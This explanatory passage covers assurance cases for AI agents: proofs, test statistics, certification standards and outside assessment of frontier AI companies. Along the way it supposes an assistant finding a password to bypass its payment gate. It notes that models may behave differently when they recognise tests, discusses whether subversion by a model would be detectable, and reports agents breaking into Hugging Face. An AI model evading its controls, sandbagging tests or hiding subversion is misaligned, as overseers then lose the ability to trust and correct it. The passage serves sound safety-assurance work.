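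The checker cannot test whether the equations describe the real grid. A similar gap has appeared even in pure mathematics. OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as both a paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean version does not faithfully translate the paper. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the one proved in Lean. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

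This doesn't undermine the Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The statement of a famous mathematical conjecture is usually short, and experts agreed on it long before anyone proved it. But a theorem about an agent includes the entire model of its environment, which may be long, new and specific to one company. The model of just one component of NASA's Remote Agent was 500 lines long. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will need better tools to audit them.

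A stronger prover can even make a bad model more dangerous. In ordinary logic, contradictory assumptions imply every statement. Suppose the payment model includes the assumptions that the bank carries out every transfer exactly once and that it paid a certain transfer twice. A prover could use the contradiction to "prove" that no recipient ever gets more than $500, or more than $1. One safeguard is to check whether the prover can derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If it can, the model is wrong, but the assumptions may be false even if it can't.

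Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but doubted it would help much with modelling. One reason was that experts had already spent decades on these problems, so adding AI systems as capable as human experts would not make a decisive difference. The results in mathematics weaken that argument, since AI quickly solved problems that had resisted experts for decades. AI systems may also become good at writing world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues hope.

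Reasoning alone can settle a mathematical conjecture, but checking a world model also requires measurements. Defector makes this point about physics, where only experiments can decide between two consistent theories. Similarly, to find out whether the transfer tool pays twice after a lost connection, someone has to cut the connection during a test payment and look at the bank's records. An AI agent could run thousands of such tests in a day, but learning how a new virus affects people takes as long as the disease takes to run its course.

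## Combining proofs, tests and arguments into an assurance case

Before a company lets the payment assistant handle real money, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. That person may have a proof about the gate, test results for the judge, and several unchecked assumptions about the bank. An assurance case sets all of this out as one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many engineers call it a safety case, and *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) reports that a range of UK standards have adopted the practice.

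### A short case for the payment assistant

An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. The case also lists ways a claim could be false despite the evidence, and has to address each of them. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, for example in Goal Structuring Notation.

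The top claim should name the system, the job and the period. For the payment assistant, it could be: "For the next three months, with its current model and tools, the assistant can pay invoices unsupervised. It will keep P2 and P3, and it will break P1 in at most one task in 1,000." The test results in this example are invented.

| Supporting claim | Status | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
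| The gate never releases a transfer that takes a recipient's recorded total for the day above $500 | proved | a machine-checked proof about the gate's code | the company may be running a newer version of the code |
| Once the gate has recorded a revocation, it releases no emails or transfers | proved | a model checker's search | the gate may learn of the revocation late |
| The bank carries out each released transfer exactly once | measured | 3,000 test payments with dropped connections, none paid twice | the bank may change its software |
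| Personal data reaches an unapproved recipient in at most one task in 1,000 | measured | 3,000 test tasks without a leak | an attacker may write emails that fool the judge |
| The assistant can reach the bank and the mail server only through the gate | assumed | none | the assistant may find a password |

The top claim would fail if the last assumption alone were false. If the assistant finds the bank's password in an old email, it can log in and send a supplier $5,000. With the mail server's password, it can also send emails after the user has revoked access. Both proofs would still be correct, because they cover only what the gate releases. An error in the claim about the bank would do less damage. A supplier might get paid twice, but P1 and P3 would still hold.

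The company should therefore work on the last row first. Once engineers have removed passwords and other network connections from the assistant's environment, they could try to make a payment without the gate. A measurement would then support the claim, though only for the routes they tried. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the argument failed because a similar claim, that the test machines had no internet access, was false.

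An assistant that does nothing satisfies every row, so a real case would also need a claim that the invoices get paid.

### What clean tests can show

The table turns 3,000 clean tasks into a limit of one leak in 1,000. If each task has the same chance p of failing, and the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

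(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A company therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that an agent fails at most once in 100,000 tasks. If one of those tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the company would need about 474,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to reach its target. If it repairs the fault instead, it has a new system to test.

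Computers can run that many tests. At ten minutes each, 300,000 tasks take 50,000 hours, or 50 hours with 1,000 copies of the agent running at once. Making the tests independent and representative is harder.

Suppose the company runs 300 different tasks 1,000 times each. If every task either always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information and the bound is no tighter than 1%. Real agents are close to this. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome throughout.

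Tests are representative if they resemble the agent's future work, but an adaptive attacker will look for situations unlike those tested. Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them and behaves differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists evaluation awareness among the tendencies that have become a major challenge for safety testing.

The bound is also only valid if every failure is detected. If the scoring program catches only half of all leaks, the true bound is twice as high.

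In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. A typical target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

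Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the software and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult, so the versions may fail together. Measuring how often they do would again take hundreds of millions of hours.

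The payment assistant does not need such a low failure rate, but an agent that controls a power grid might. Proofs can provide some of the missing evidence because they cover every case in the model. But nobody can test whether a proof's assumptions fail less often than once in a billion hours either.

### After a model update

Suppose the company replaces the language model behind the assistant. The proofs about the gate still hold because they never relied on the model, and so do the tests of the bank. But the 3,000 clean tasks are evidence about an assistant that the company no longer uses. The new model may write different emails, and the judge may miss more of the ones it should catch.

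The old test results still have some value because the new model may behave much like the old one. To count them, the company has to add that similarity to its assurance case as an assumption. Otherwise it has to start counting again from zero. If it updates the model every month and wants a bound of one in 100,000, it needs 10,000 clean tests a day to finish before the next update.

Developers of large models usually rerun a fixed set of evaluations. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested two models, found that neither reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and applied the safeguards it had already designed for GPT-5.6. It ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use. A company whose agent runs at a higher setting would need its own tests.

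An update can also invalidate a claim that looks unrelated to the model. Engineers may have concluded that the assistant cannot get around the gate because the old model tried and failed, but a more capable model may succeed. Evidence from the network's configuration would still be valid after the update.

### Why a proof also needs tests

Winikoff concluded that formal verification on its own is too narrow for the assurance of agents. The paper's example is a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. The robot stores how much rubbish it believes is on each square, or "unknown" if it hasn't looked there.

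Winikoff first proves that the robot always finishes, using a quantity that shrinks as the robot makes progress:

M = (rubbish carried)/2 + (rubbish believed to be on the squares)

An unknown square counts as one unit more than the most any square can hold, so looking at it lowers M. Picking up a unit of rubbish lowers M by a half, and dropping rubbish in a bin lowers it further. Moving leaves M unchanged, but after a move the robot always looks, picks up or drops. M must therefore reach zero, which means the robot carries nothing and believes every square is clean.

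The program can still fail despite the proof, which relies on the unstated assumptions that at least one bin exists and that the robot's beliefs match the world. If there are no bins, the robot has nowhere to take its load. If it believes that a dirty square is clean, it never goes there, and it stops with rubbish still on the ground. If it believes that a clean square is dirty, it tries forever to pick up rubbish that isn't there.

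Tests exposed these assumptions quickly. Winikoff ran the program from all 35.8 million starting positions within set limits on a grid of four squares and found four kinds of error in 44 minutes. A separate trial without bins revealed a fifth. A hundred random tests had found only two of the first four kinds, while 1,000 found all four.

These comparisons are part of a method for connecting tests to proofs in small steps, each of which changes one thing:

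1. Compare random tests of the program with a run through every case up to a small size. If both find the same errors, the random tests were probably sufficient.
2. Run through the same cases in the abstract model that the proof uses. If the errors match, the model probably describes the program.
3. Compare those results with the proof. If the model fails in a case that the proof is supposed to cover, the proof has a hidden assumption.

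After Winikoff added the missing assumptions, the model passed every case. The proof then extended this result to grids of any size, which testing could not do. But the robot is a very small example, and Winikoff describes the method as tentative.

Proofs can also be combined across the stages of a task. Suppose one test shows that the payment assistant reads invoices correctly, and another shows that it pays correctly from a tidy list. The list it produces from real invoices may differ from the one in the second test, so the two tests may not cover the whole task. With proofs, an engineer can show that the first stage's output always meets the second stage's assumptions, so that the two proofs together cover the whole task.

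Winikoff also objects more broadly that many accidents don't come from errors in code. The paper cites Donald MacKenzie's study of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused more than 90% of them, physical faults about 4%, and software errors no more than 3%. These figures are old, and the share of software errors may be low partly because engineers had checked the most dangerous software carefully. But faulty interaction could easily affect the payment assistant too. If it asks for approval 50 times a day, the user may start to click "yes" without reading, and a proof that every large payment has an approval would still be correct.

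### When aviation accepts a proof instead of a test

Aviation has explicit rules for combining the two kinds of evidence. Authorities approve software on aircraft under a standard called DO-178C, which normally requires developers to test the code against its requirements. DO-333, a supplement from 2011, allows formal proof to replace some of these tests under several conditions:

- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
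- The method is sound.
- The developers state and justify every assumption.
- If the proof is about the source code, the developers also show that the result carries over to the compiled program that runs on the aircraft.

Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about code cannot show that the code and the computer work together as expected.

A payment gate could plausibly meet conditions like these. AWS's proof about the specification of its Cedar rule language could not alone replace tests of the running code, because AWS uses tests to check that the code matches the specification. The language model that chooses the actions could not meet the conditions, because nobody has written precise requirements for everything it should do.

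Approval under such a standard is called certification. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations, and stresses that this is more a legal judgement than a scientific one. The paper found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty. A company that wanted an agent certified would therefore have few written requirements to prove or test against.

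### The quality of the evidence on agents

An assurance case may also cite published research, for example to argue that gates reduce violations. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and used GRADE, a rating system from medicine, to rate how far readers can trust the field's nine main claims. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the reported figure is likely to differ substantially from the true one. These seven include the claims that gates enforcing temporal rules achieve full compliance in closed domains and that checks of workflow graphs find structural defects in under a second.

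Two claims reached "Moderate" and none reached "High", and neither of the two is evidence that an agent is safe. The first is that none of the 16 agents tested on a broad safety benchmark of 2,000 cases scored above 60%. The second is that language models write grammatically correct temporal formulas more than 90% of the time.

Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each of these problems it had: weak study methods, conflicting results, narrow test settings, and too little data. The seven lowest-rated claims each lost three levels. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". If the claims had started there, one problem each would have put all nine at the bottom.

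One of the seven figures, for the accuracy of translations into the planning language PDDL, no longer describes the best models.

The ratings apply to measurements. A theorem about which rules a gate can enforce is just as certain even if few people have tested gates. But a company that relies on a published success rate should treat it as an assumption until it has measured the rate on its own agent.

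The review has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when three of the review's authors repeated part of the search, they found 11 relevant records it had missed. All three also judged three of the included studies off topic. Dantas and colleagues found no main claim that several independent groups had confirmed. To improve the evidence, they recommend that researchers publish their code, fix the exact model version and settings, report the uncertainty over repeated runs, and have several laboratories run the same tasks.

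### Safety cases for frontier models

AI companies have begun to make similar arguments about their most capable models. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards, partly to complement its own safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

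- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Much of the rest depends on the claim about detection. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any sign, a record of internal use with no known attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. The claim about evaluations has the usual limits of testing. So even good evidence for all four claims could fall well short of a proof.

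Outside review can also improve a case. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines described in the updated review.

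### What outside assessors check

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI committed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

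CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and ITPro describe what the first assessors will examine.

| Company | Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | the company's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
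| OpenAI | METR | alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) |
| OpenAI | Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training |

The assessors differ in their access and their freedom to publish. Six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, however, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

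At OpenAI, Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. They can publish what they learn in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

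If a company removes the evidence behind a conclusion, readers have to trust the assessor for that part of the case. Assessors may also have too little time to analyze all the evidence themselves. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often missed key details or were wrong.

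None of the reported terms requires a formal proof. The assessors work mainly with tests, training records, monitoring data and interviews. This evidence suits most of their questions, because nobody has a formal definition of "subversion" that a prover could use.

Some narrower questions have precise answers, such as whether the network rules around a test allow any connection to the outside. An assessor could ask for a machine-checked proof that they allow none, then try to connect from inside the test. The assessor could check the proof without relying on what employees say, and the company could publish the exact statement proved and its assumptions while keeping the details of its network secret.
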